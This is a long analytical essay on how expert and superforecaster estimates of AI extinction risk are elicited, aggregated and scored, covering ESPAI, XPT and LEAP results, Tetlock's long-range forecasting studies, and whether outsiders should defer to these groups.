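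Rounding also makes small differences in wording matter. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 figures in one passage as the share of people who gave "a greater than 10% chance" and elsewhere as the share who gave 10 percent or more. So many people answered exactly 10 percent that these can't be the same group. The abstract and charts support "10 percent or more", and the share who gave strictly more must be a good deal smaller.

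Asking people to choose a band instead of a number doesn't solve the problem. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a band from 40 to 60 percent, so someone who moved from 59 to 61 percent would change bands, while someone who moved from 41 to 59 would not.

### Percentages or odds

The effect was much larger in research connected with XPT, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different formats. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that this group's estimates were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude, which is roughly the difference between 5 percent and 1 in 20 million.

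If AI researchers respond the same way, someone who writes 5 percent may only mean "very unlikely" and might have written 1 in 10,000 on a different form. A 26-fold drop, far smaller than the one among the graduates, would take the researchers' 10 percent down to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI answers around 5 percent come from people whose real estimates are tiny. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10, 20 or 50 percent, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere but the ones around 5 were confused. As far as AI Impacts knows, the effect has appeared only once.

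These are good arguments against a million-fold error, but they don't rule out a smaller one. People who would have said 1 in 200 on an odds scale may say 2 or 5 percent because it never occurs to them to answer below 1 percent.

AI Impacts also argues that if examples of other small probabilities reliably lowered estimates, people who have thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower ones, because they will have already come across such examples. Their estimates are similar or somewhat higher. The argument is weaker than it looks because worried people are more likely to think about AI in the first place, as Grace and colleagues themselves point out.

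The low answers aren't obviously more accurate than the high ones either. People who have just read about lightning could infer that the organisers expect a tiny number, just as people given a scale from 0 to 100 could infer that they should avoid decimals. The graduates also saw the examples of rare events and the new answer format together, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. A fairer test would give some AI researchers the odds format with examples of both common and rare events, and the rest the usual question.

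### Two dates for nearly the same event

ESPAI respondents also give inconsistent answers about when AI will be able to do human work, a subject much closer to their own expertise. Some estimate when HLMI, which covers every task, will be feasible, while others estimate when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two dates ought to be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

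| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of automating all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has shrunk since 2022 but is still several decades long. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. Only respondents who get the HLMI question are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about full automation, those who get the occupations question consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last that machines can do. Picturing people in specific jobs may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also picture machines actually replacing everyone, although they are told in both questions to consider only feasibility.

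Answers also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. Half of the respondents name the year by which an event will have a given probability, and the other half give the probability that it will happen by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the individual answers from 2023. Among those who named years, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median for 20 years was only 30 percent, and it reached 50 percent at 40 years.

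Adamczewski recommends combining the task and occupation questions, partly because he found that the earlier HLMI dates get far more publicity. For the 2023 survey, he also used medians where Grace and colleagues used means. His combined estimate gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, compared with the widely reported date of 2047.

A person's answer to the 100-year risk question presumably depends on when she expects powerful AI. Machines that can do everything from 2042 would have about eighty years to cause a catastrophe before the deadline, compared with about twenty-five if they can't until 2098. Respondents could therefore give different probabilities just because some thought about tasks and others about jobs. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of their survey's forecasts, since changes that shouldn't matter shift even the aggregate answers.

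### Five answers, three summaries

The overall estimate depends on how the answers are combined. If five experts answered 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 80 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 21.2 percent.

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. First turn each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p), so that 20 percent becomes 0.25 and 80 percent becomes 4. Then multiply all n odds together and take the nth root:

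G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The last step converts G, the geometric mean of the odds, back into a probability, G/(1 + G). The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 4. Their product is about 0.00000053, its fifth root is 0.0556, and 0.0556/1.0556 is 5.3 percent. This is so close to the median only by coincidence, as changing one answer at a time shows.

| Answers (%) | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
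|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 80 | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20, **40** | 5% | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| **0.0001**, 1, 5, 20, 80 | 5% | 21.2% | 1.4% |
| **0**, 1, 5, 20, 80 | 5% | 21.2% | 0% |

If the most worried of the five people lowers their estimate from 80 to 40 percent, the mean falls by more than a third and the geometric mean of odds by somewhat less. If the least worried person lowers theirs from one in a thousand to one in a million, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by almost three-quarters. If that person answers zero, the geometric mean of odds becomes zero whatever the other four believe. The median stays at 5 percent in all three cases because it depends only on the middle estimate.

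A single answer of 0 percent makes the geometric mean of odds useless, and ESPAI has many. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with the middle 90 percent of them between 0 and 70, so at least about one respondent in twenty answered 0. An answer of 100 percent has infinite odds, so the calculation for the whole group requires multiplying zero by infinity, which has no defined result.

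Adamczewski had the same problem with the timing forecasts. One remedy is winsorizing, which replaces the most extreme answers with less extreme ones, for example by raising everything below 0.1 percent to 0.1 percent. He considers this too subjective for a headline result because the choice of limit has a massive effect. In the five-person example, replacing the zero with 0.1 percent gives 5.3 percent, and replacing it with one in a million gives 1.4 percent. The effect would be smaller in a large survey. If one answer in twenty were zero, each tenfold reduction in the lower limit would cut the group's odds by about 11 percent.

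AI Impacts suspects that many of the 0 and 1 percent answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and notes that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. But it would greatly affect the geometric mean of odds, which depends on whether the people who wrote 0 meant one in a thousand or one in a billion. ESPAI doesn't record which they meant.

### What each summary is good for

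The median is the easiest average to defend as a description of a group, because a few people who misread the question or answer as a joke can't change it much. In 2023 the ESPAI team discarded timing answers from 206 people who had said that an event would become less likely to have happened as the years went by, which is impossible. On the extinction questions, the team could reject only answers below 0 or above 100, and it found two. Subtler mistakes are still in the data. If one respondent in twenty wrote 50 percent to mean "no idea", those answers would account for 2.5 of the 16.2 percentage points in the 2023 mean.

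Each respondent's probabilities for the five long-run outcomes add up to 100 percent, but the medians needn't. The academics' medians for 2023, from extremely good to extremely bad, are 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent. These add up to 75, so nobody could coherently hold all five beliefs. The means always add up to 100, so they are at least coherent as a single set of beliefs for the group.

The mean is also the natural choice for calculating expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose an official thinks each of the five invented researchers is equally likely to be right about the chance of an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive. She should average the expected deaths from each researcher's estimate, which is the same as multiplying 8 billion by the mean probability. The result is about 1.7 billion deaths. Using the median would give 400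 million, and that figure would be the same if the most worried researcher had said 6 percent instead of 80.

However, three-quarters of the 1.7 billion comes from that one researcher's estimate. If the official has reason to think that people who say 80 percent are usually overconfident, she should give their estimates less weight instead of using the plain mean. She can't work out how much weight they deserve from the calculation itself.

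One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that the arithmetic mean is barely affected by large differences between small probabilities. In Adamczewski's illustration, two people say 1 and 10 percent, and then the first lowers her estimate tenfold, to 0.1 percent. The arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2 to 1.0 percent. If she has good evidence for such a low number, the group's estimate should reflect it.

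The geometric mean of the odds also responds to new evidence as a single person would. If a discovery doubled everyone's odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean would double too. In the five-person example, the arithmetic mean would rise only from 21.2 to 26.8 percent, while a person who started at 21.2 percent and doubled her odds would end up at 35 percent.

These advantages depend on taking extreme answers at face value, which is hard to justify when people chose from a few round numbers in a short survey. The method makes much more sense with forecasters who work on a question for weeks and distinguish carefully between 0.1 and 0.01 percent. Adamczewski chose the median for the timing data, mainly for convenience, and has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. The median is probably the best of the three for describing what ESPAI respondents believe, provided that something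 else shows how much they disagree, but it is a poor estimate of expected harm.

### People who decline to give a number

None of these methods can include someone who refuses to answer. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI will cause humanity's downfall before 2050. It defined downfall as extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said that far too little is known to make an estimate.

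Omni doesn't give the size of each group, but even a moderate number of refusals can determine the median. Suppose 24 of 50 people answer 1 percent, 3 answer 70 and 23 decline. The median of the 27 answers is 1 percent. If the organisers had insisted on a number and the 23 had written 10, the median would have been 10 percent.

Very few ESPAI respondents skipped the direct question. Nordic experts are unlikely to be the only cautious ones, so the ESPAI figures probably include many people who would have told a journalist that they couldn't say. Their 5 or 10 percent may mean "not zero, but I don't know", yet it counts as much as the answer of someone who has worked on the question for years.

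People who refuse to give a number have a point, because a number looks like the product of a method, and experts have no agreed method for this one. AI Impacts replies that policy rests on guesses anyway, and that the researchers' guesses corrected a common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. But correcting that belief takes much less than a median, since it would be enough to know that many researchers don't regard the risk as negligible.

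Treating a refusal as zero would be a mistake, because someone who says that nobody knows enough to estimate the risk also thinks that nobody knows enough to rule it out. A survey could include her by asking for a range. An answer of "anywhere from 0.01 to 50 percent" would show how unsure she is, which neither a refusal nor a reluctant 5 percent does. ESPAI doesn't ask for ranges on its extinction questions.

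### The same median from very different answers

The 2023 median of 5 percent does not show how widely the 1,321 respondents disagreed. At least one in twenty wrote 0, about a quarter gave 20 percent or more, and some were certain of disaster. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the mean, was 23 points.

In his main study, Kauk put the general question, word for word, to 241 large language models. Their median was 10 percent, the same as the researchers' in December 2024, but the middle 90 percent of their estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Anyone who saw only the two medians would think that the researchers and the models agreed. Kauk doesn't regard the models' answers as independent judgements. The models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned experts,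 polls or the like.

A median can fall where hardly anyone's opinion lies. When Adamczewski plotted the 2023 respondents' probabilities that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster near 0 and another near 100. The median of such a group can change a lot if a few people move from one cluster to the other. The risk estimates are lopsided rather than split in two, with most answers low and a long tail of high ones.

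Adamczewski proposes publishing the range of the middle half of answers beside every median. For full automation by 2048, the median probability he reports is 20 percent, and the middle half of answers runs from 1 to 60 percent.

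## Whether anyone has shown skill at forecasts this long

Careful wording and a sensible average can't help if respondents have no idea what will happen. Much of the evidence on how well experts forecast comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has collected and scored their predictions since the 1980s and is now chief scientist of the institute behind XPT and LEAP.

### Forecasts of a few months or years

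In a study that ran for almost 20 years, Tetlock asked specialists to predict political and economic events and checked how the predictions turned out. He published it in 2005. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book of the same name, each question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, keep its position or gain. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed.

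Specialists in the study struggled to beat educated people from other fields, and they had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and the economy. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) points out that the study didn't show that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though people often cite it as proof of that. Accuracy also fell as the horizon lengthened from one year to five. The main study provides almost no evidence about longer horizons, because nearly all its forecasts came due by 2003.

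Tetlock went on to co-lead the Good Judgment Project, which from 2011 entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence research agency. The project called its most accurate volunteers superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues cite estimates that selecting such people improves accuracy by 25 to 40 percent and that training forecasters improves it by 8 to 12 percent. The publisher of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) advertises superforecasters as outperforming intelligence analysts who could see classified data. That comparison set the project's statistically combined forecasts against a prediction market for analysts, so some of the advantage may come from how the project combined its forecasts.

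Superforecasters have shown real skill, but on questions that mostly closed within a few months and nearly always within a year. For example, they might forecast whether a president would still be in office in June, and in June they would learn the answer and could adjust. In 2022, some of the same people forecast the risk of extinction by 2100 for the XPT, a horizon of 78 years.

### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

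Old predictions about the distant future are hard to score, which limits their use as evidence of longer-range skill. Open Philanthropy explains that many are too vague to be called true or false, and others depend on information that is secret, unreliable or no longer collected.

Tetlock and colleagues had better data, almost by accident, from small side exercises to their main study. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave probabilities for events within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of those periods ended in 2022. Both groups judged which of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare themselves nuclear powers and test a weapon. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation.

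The researchers chose borders and nuclear arsenals to give forecasters a fair chance, because both change slowly and an informed person can name some of the causes. Over 25 years, 12 percent of the nuclear candidates changed status and 23 percent of the borders moved.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better and a constant answer of 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear: 5, 10, 25 years | Borders: 5, 10, 25 years |
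|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.15 |
| Other participants | 0.03, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.15 |
| "Nothing will change" | 0.02, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.10, 0.13, 0.23 |
| The true rate of change, for every case | 0.02, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.17 |

The specialists did well on nuclear weapons. At 25 years, their error was half that of a rule based on the actual number of candidates that changed, which nobody could have known in advance. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9 percent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 percent among the other participants, so they weren't just more alarmed than everyone else. The specialists had no advantage on borders, where errors grew with time two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

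This study by Tetlock and colleagues is the best evidence that anyone can forecast decades ahead, and it rules out the claim that nobody ever can. But the evidence is thin, because only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status and only 15 participants counted as proliferation specialists. The main statistical test also treats each case at each horizon as a separate observation, although Pakistan within 10 years and Pakistan within 25 are nearly the same question. Participants spent only about a minute on each country, however, and might have done better with more time. Tetlock and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

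They also extend the curves to 50 and 100 years, where the nuclear specialists still do better than a constant forecast of 50 percent. That is very easy to do for rare events. Always predicting no change, which takes no skill, had an error score of 0.12 at 25 years, less than half that of the constant 50 percent forecast.

The answer scale is the study's most serious limitation for the dispute about AI. Participants chose a probability from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, with instructions to round down to 0 if it was closer to 0 than to 10. About 65 percent of answers were 0. Someone who believed 0.38 percent and someone who believed 3 percent would both have answered 0, so even this study, which has the longest scored horizon, could not have distinguished XPT's superforecasters from its AI experts.

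The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists said 5 percent within 10 years and 11 percent within 25, while the others said 13 and 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, and worse still under a logarithmic rule, which penalizes low probabilities for events that happen. Tetlock and colleagues call this "a cautionary tale" and add that no one will ever know whether the true risk was 5 percent a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 percent a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear use is 0.95²⁵, or 28 percent, so the absence of use doesn't rule out a risk that high.

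### The first scores from the 2022 tournament

XPT offers a more direct test, because 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the people who gave 0.38 and 3 percent had answered those too. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

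The two groups were not equally accurate on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved on three standard tests (competition mathematics, exam questions across many subjects, and reading comprehension of long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
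| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. The four results clearly aren't independent, since one general advance in language models lay behind all of them, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the ratios between the columns, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, would therefore overstate the evidence.

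The experts' advantage on AI disappears in the overall scores partly because they also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where it didn't come. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000. The actual amount was 10,000 tonnes.

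Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals were. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

Accuracy on these questions wasn't correlated with estimates of risk by 2100. This doesn't prove that short-run skill is unrelated to judging long-run risk, because the 38 questions, many about unlikely events that didn't happen, measure individual skill rather poorly, and a noisy measure can hide a real correlation.

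### What other AI forecasts have shown

Newer forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In late 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, more than four years earlier than forecast. But a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the median forecast for 2026 implied.

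Another set of forecasts has not yet been resolved but already looks too low. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast how long a software task an AI system would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

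ESPAI's milestones have a more mixed record. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school history essay by 2026, and pupils were handing in ChatGPT's essays by early 2023. They also gave a robot an even chance of folding laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still thought that lay ahead. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had later predicted dates in the newer waves. Some of this delay was automatic, because respondents in 2023 had to name 2023 or later even for a task once expected by 2020. Outsiders also often can't tell whether a milestone has been met, because a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year "if they chose to".

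Revising a forecast after new evidence is sensible, but the HLMI date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that at least the 2022 date was based on much less knowledge than its precision implied.

People who worry a lot about AI have a short forecasting record too, and it is fairly good. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best system scored 40.7. For a test of machine-learning engineering, the median was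 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were much too low for cybersecurity tasks (62 percent expected, 82 achieved) and even further off for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion expected, $30.4 billion achieved).

Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. Across the seven questions with such ranges, the share that contained the answer ran from 58 to 87 percent and averaged 77. For a worried group, they were fairly well calibrated over one year. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, so once again neither camp forecast better.

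### Faster progress and greater danger

The probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 is roughly q × r, where q is the probability that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then and r is the probability that, if it does, it kills everyone in the time remaining. Benchmarks are evidence mainly about q, so the fact that people underestimated AI's performance on them does not by itself show that they underestimated the risk.

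Many sceptics already thought powerful AI was likely to arrive. Those in the 2023 experiment with worried and sceptical participants put the probability at 90 percent. If a superforecaster whose overall risk estimate was 0.38 percent gave the same probability, learning that powerful AI was certain to arrive would raise her estimate only to 0.42 percent (0.38 divided by 0.9).

An earlier arrival also leaves more years for something to go wrong. Suppose she expected powerful AI in 2070, with a small, constant risk each year after that, and now expects it in 2040. The period of risk before 2100 doubles from 30 years to 60, and her estimate rises from 0.38 to about 0.76 percent. That is still well short of the eightfold increase she would need to reach the AI experts' 3 percent.

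q and r are not entirely separate. If progress is fast, governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare, so r may rise as well. LEAP's median expert thought a global catastrophe five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow. Multiplying 0.38 percent by five would give 1.9 percent, although the factor comes from different people answering a question about a different outcome. A forecaster's failure to foresee a gold-level Olympiad result is also a reason to trust her views on AI less, including her views on what happens after powerful AI arrives. Her estimate of r is therefore less reliable, but it could be too high or too low.

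Forecasting errors about dangerous abilities are more informative than errors about exams. The forecasters in the AI Digest survey gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much a model could help a person without expertise. Sceptics and worried experts disagree about several steps, including whether AI could supply the means of mass killing, so this error is some evidence about r. But the rating is one company's assessment of its own products, made partly out of caution, and a high rating falls far short of an ability to kill everyone.

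### Survival would be very weak evidence

Suppose someone in 2026 thinks that 3 percent and 0.38 percent are equally likely to be the right probability of human extinction by 2100. If humanity survives to 2100, how much more likely should she then think the lower figure is?

Survival has a probability of 0.97 if 3 percent is right and 0.9962 if 0.38 percent is right. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome supports one figure over the other, is 0.97/0.9962, or about 0.974. Multiplying her even odds by 0.974 would leave the 3 percent figure with a 49.3 percent chance of being right, less than one percentage point below where she started three-quarters of a century earlier.

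She would learn even less from survival to an earlier date. For 2050, the AI experts' 1.1 percent and the superforecasters' 0.03 percent imply chances of survival whose ratio is 0.989. For the lower forecast for 2100 to become 20 times as credible as the higher one, humanity would have to survive about 112 centuries in a row, each as dangerous as this one. Survival would be only weak evidence against a much higher forecast, too. Someone who initially thought 20 percent and 0.38 percent equally likely to be right would still give the 20 percent figure a 44.5 percent chance after humanity survived the century.

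Extinction would favour a forecast of 3 percent over one of 0.38 percent by a factor of nearly eight (0.03/0.0038), but people could only ever observe survival, which hardly distinguishes the two forecasts.

### Four difficulties at once

*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that the XPT's long-range answers "read more like opinion polls" than predictions. We can make this criticism more precise with the evidence so far.

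Forecasts of AI extinction have a long horizon, no past cases, no feedback and a probability too small to check. People have coped with each of these difficulties separately. Nuclear proliferation specialists showed skill over a 25-year horizon. Insurers can estimate tiny probabilities because they have records of millions of policies, and good forecasters sometimes do well on events without precedent because they have learned from their errors on many other questions.

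Skill at forecasting extinction from AI is hard to test because each difficulty rules out the usual remedy for another. Small probabilities are normally tested against many cases, but here there are none. Forecasters could practise on similar questions instead, but nobody knows which questions are similar enough, and the feedback that could show this wouldn't arrive within a working life. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong for her whole career without ever finding out.

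One XPT question was about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* reports that the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 42 percent during the tournament, while the spread of the experts' answers roughly tripled. Without an outcome to check against, the superforecasters' growing agreement doesn't show that they became more accurate, since they may only have moved toward one another's answers.

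*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration on when AGI will arrive. That is the easier question, so forecasters are even further from showing calibration on AGI's consequences.

### What indicators and conditional forecasts can test

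Defenders of long-range forecasting reply that if extinction would follow a series of earlier events, forecasters can predict those events and be scored on them well before 2100. LEAP has begun doing this. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Assuming that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, both groups gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031.

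Such questions will build up a record, but it may not help settle the dispute. Someone who thinks extinction nearly impossible can still expect many deadly accidents, as the superforecasters do. The best early question that participants in the 2023 experiment found would have closed only about 5 percent of the gap between sceptics and worried experts.

Indicators can also miss the event they are meant to detect. On 12 June 2026, two days after the LEAP survey closed, the American government ordered that foreign nationals lose access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order looks a lot like a government restricting AI on grounds of danger, but it didn't count because the question was about initial releases and these models were already out.

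Conditional forecasts are more promising, because they can reveal differences that are lost in a single number. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, one forecaster in 1997 gives North Korea a 20 percent chance of surviving another ten years, and a 90 percent chance of getting the bomb if it survives. Another gives it a 90 percent chance of surviving, and a 20 percent chance of getting the bomb if it does. Both therefore put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007 at 18 percent. North Korea survived and tested a weapon in 2006, so the two 18 percent forecasts score equally poorly, even though the first forecaster misjudged the regime's stability and the second misjudged its weapons programme.

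Two people who both put AI extinction at 0.4 percent could have different reasons. One thinks there is a 1 percent chance that superhuman AI arrives this century and a 40 percent chance that it then kills everyone. The other thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it arrives and a 1 percent chance that it then kills everyone. If such a system arrives, the first should raise her estimate to 40 percent and the second only to 1 percent. Published medians for extinction don't show which of these views the sceptics hold. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment mostly expected powerful AI and thought humanity would probably survive it, so its arrival wouldn't do much to change their minds.

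Some conditional forecasts will soon be partly testable. LEAP's median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $31 billion in 2026 if AI progress is rapid by 2030, and $25 billion if it is slow. But only one scenario can occur, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. Conditioning also removes only the easier uncertainties. The most important conditional forecast, the chance of extinction given superhuman AI, is as hard to check as the original question.

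### Does skill carry over?

A different reply is that good judgement is general. A person who weighs evidence well about next year probably weighs it better than most about next century, even if no one can check. Tetlock and colleagues report something like this for the proliferation specialists, whose lead in five-year forecasts persisted in 25-year ones. They argue that giving no weight to a good record would require certainty that some sharp break had made the past useless as a guide, and no one can justify that certainty.

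That evidence gives the forecasts some weight, but not necessarily enough to rely on them. The proliferation specialists' skill at five-year forecasts about nuclear weapons extended to 25-year forecasts on the same subject. The superforecasters' skill would have to extend from elections and oil prices to an event unlike any they have been scored on. The AI experts' skill at building the systems would have to extend to predicting how the systems, governments and companies will interact.

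Even if some forecasters were more skilled in general, their skill would not necessarily favor one answer over another. In the 1997 study, the proliferation specialists gave clearly lower probabilities of nuclear use than the others over 10 years, but nearly the same over 50 years (29 and 30 percent) and 100 years (40 and 42 percent). Tetlock and colleagues had hoped to use the better forecasting record to narrow the uncertainty about 2097, but could not because the two groups' long-range forecasts were so close.

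### The low figures have no track record either

An estimate of 0.38 percent is as much a forecast for 2100 as 3 or 10 percent is, and in one respect it is a stronger claim. The lack of demonstrated skill at forecasts this long is therefore no reason to prefer the lowest estimate, though sceptics sometimes treat it as one.

Suppose a superforecaster's reasoning leads her to a risk of 0.38 percent, but she sees a 5 percent chance that the reasoning is badly mistaken and the risk is 20 percent. Her overall estimate should be 0.95 × 0.38 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.4 percent. For her overall estimate to be 0.38 percent, she would have to put the chance of such a mistake below 2 percent. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to an Olympiad gold that AI systems won three years later, so such confidence about AI looks hard to justify.

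The same kind of doubt hardly affects a higher estimate. Someone whose reasoning leads to 10 percent, but who sees a 5 percent chance that the reasoning is mistaken and the risk is close to zero, should say 9.5 percent. Doubt about one's own reasoning therefore tends to raise very low estimates by a large factor and lower moderate ones by a small factor. The size of the effect depends on the 20 percent, which is itself a guess.

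A sceptic can answer that her low number is a default and requires no special insight. Most predictions of unprecedented disaster fail, and in XPT the rule that nothing changes did at least as well as individual forecasters. The default is a reasonable starting point, but part of the rule's score came from unlikely events that didn't happen, and someone who gives extinction a 3 percent chance also expects it not to happen. The rule was wrong on the AI tests, where scores rose sharply. Choosing 0.38 percent over 3 because such predictions usually fail also requires knowing how often they come true, to within a couple of percentage points, and there is no agreed list of comparable predictions from which to count.

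## Whether outsiders should defer to these groups

Most people who read these estimates can't check them. Singal observes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that some smart people take the danger seriously and others call it hysterical nonsense. An outsider who believes roughly what experts say about bridges or vaccines will usually be right, and she seldom looks up their track records first. So the lack of a track record on AI extinction doesn't by itself show that she should ignore the experts on that question.

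### The argument for deference

The case for trusting the experts has four steps.

1. The risk depends on how AI systems develop and how institutions respond, and estimating it takes good judgement under uncertainty.
2. Machine-learning researchers know more than outsiders about the systems, social scientists know more about the institutions, and trained forecasters are better at judging uncertainty.
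3. People who know more about what a risk depends on usually estimate it better.
4. An outsider should therefore move her own estimate towards theirs.

Published writers tend to defend only parts of the case for deference. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, wrote that tournaments like XPT "seem trustworthy" and asked whether he should lower his own estimate, which was far above both groups' medians. Hanania accepts the general rule that "when there is an expert consensus, you can probably trust it", but doesn't think it applies to AI risk. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* rejects a blunter version that it finds in press coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic: "since these are the people making the technology, surely they know best".

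Mizrahi challenges step 3 on general grounds in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. He argues that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. His claim is too strong for forecasts a few years ahead, since XPT's experts and superforecasters both clearly beat the public on the questions that had resolved by 2025. There are no results yet to test it on forecasts to 2100.

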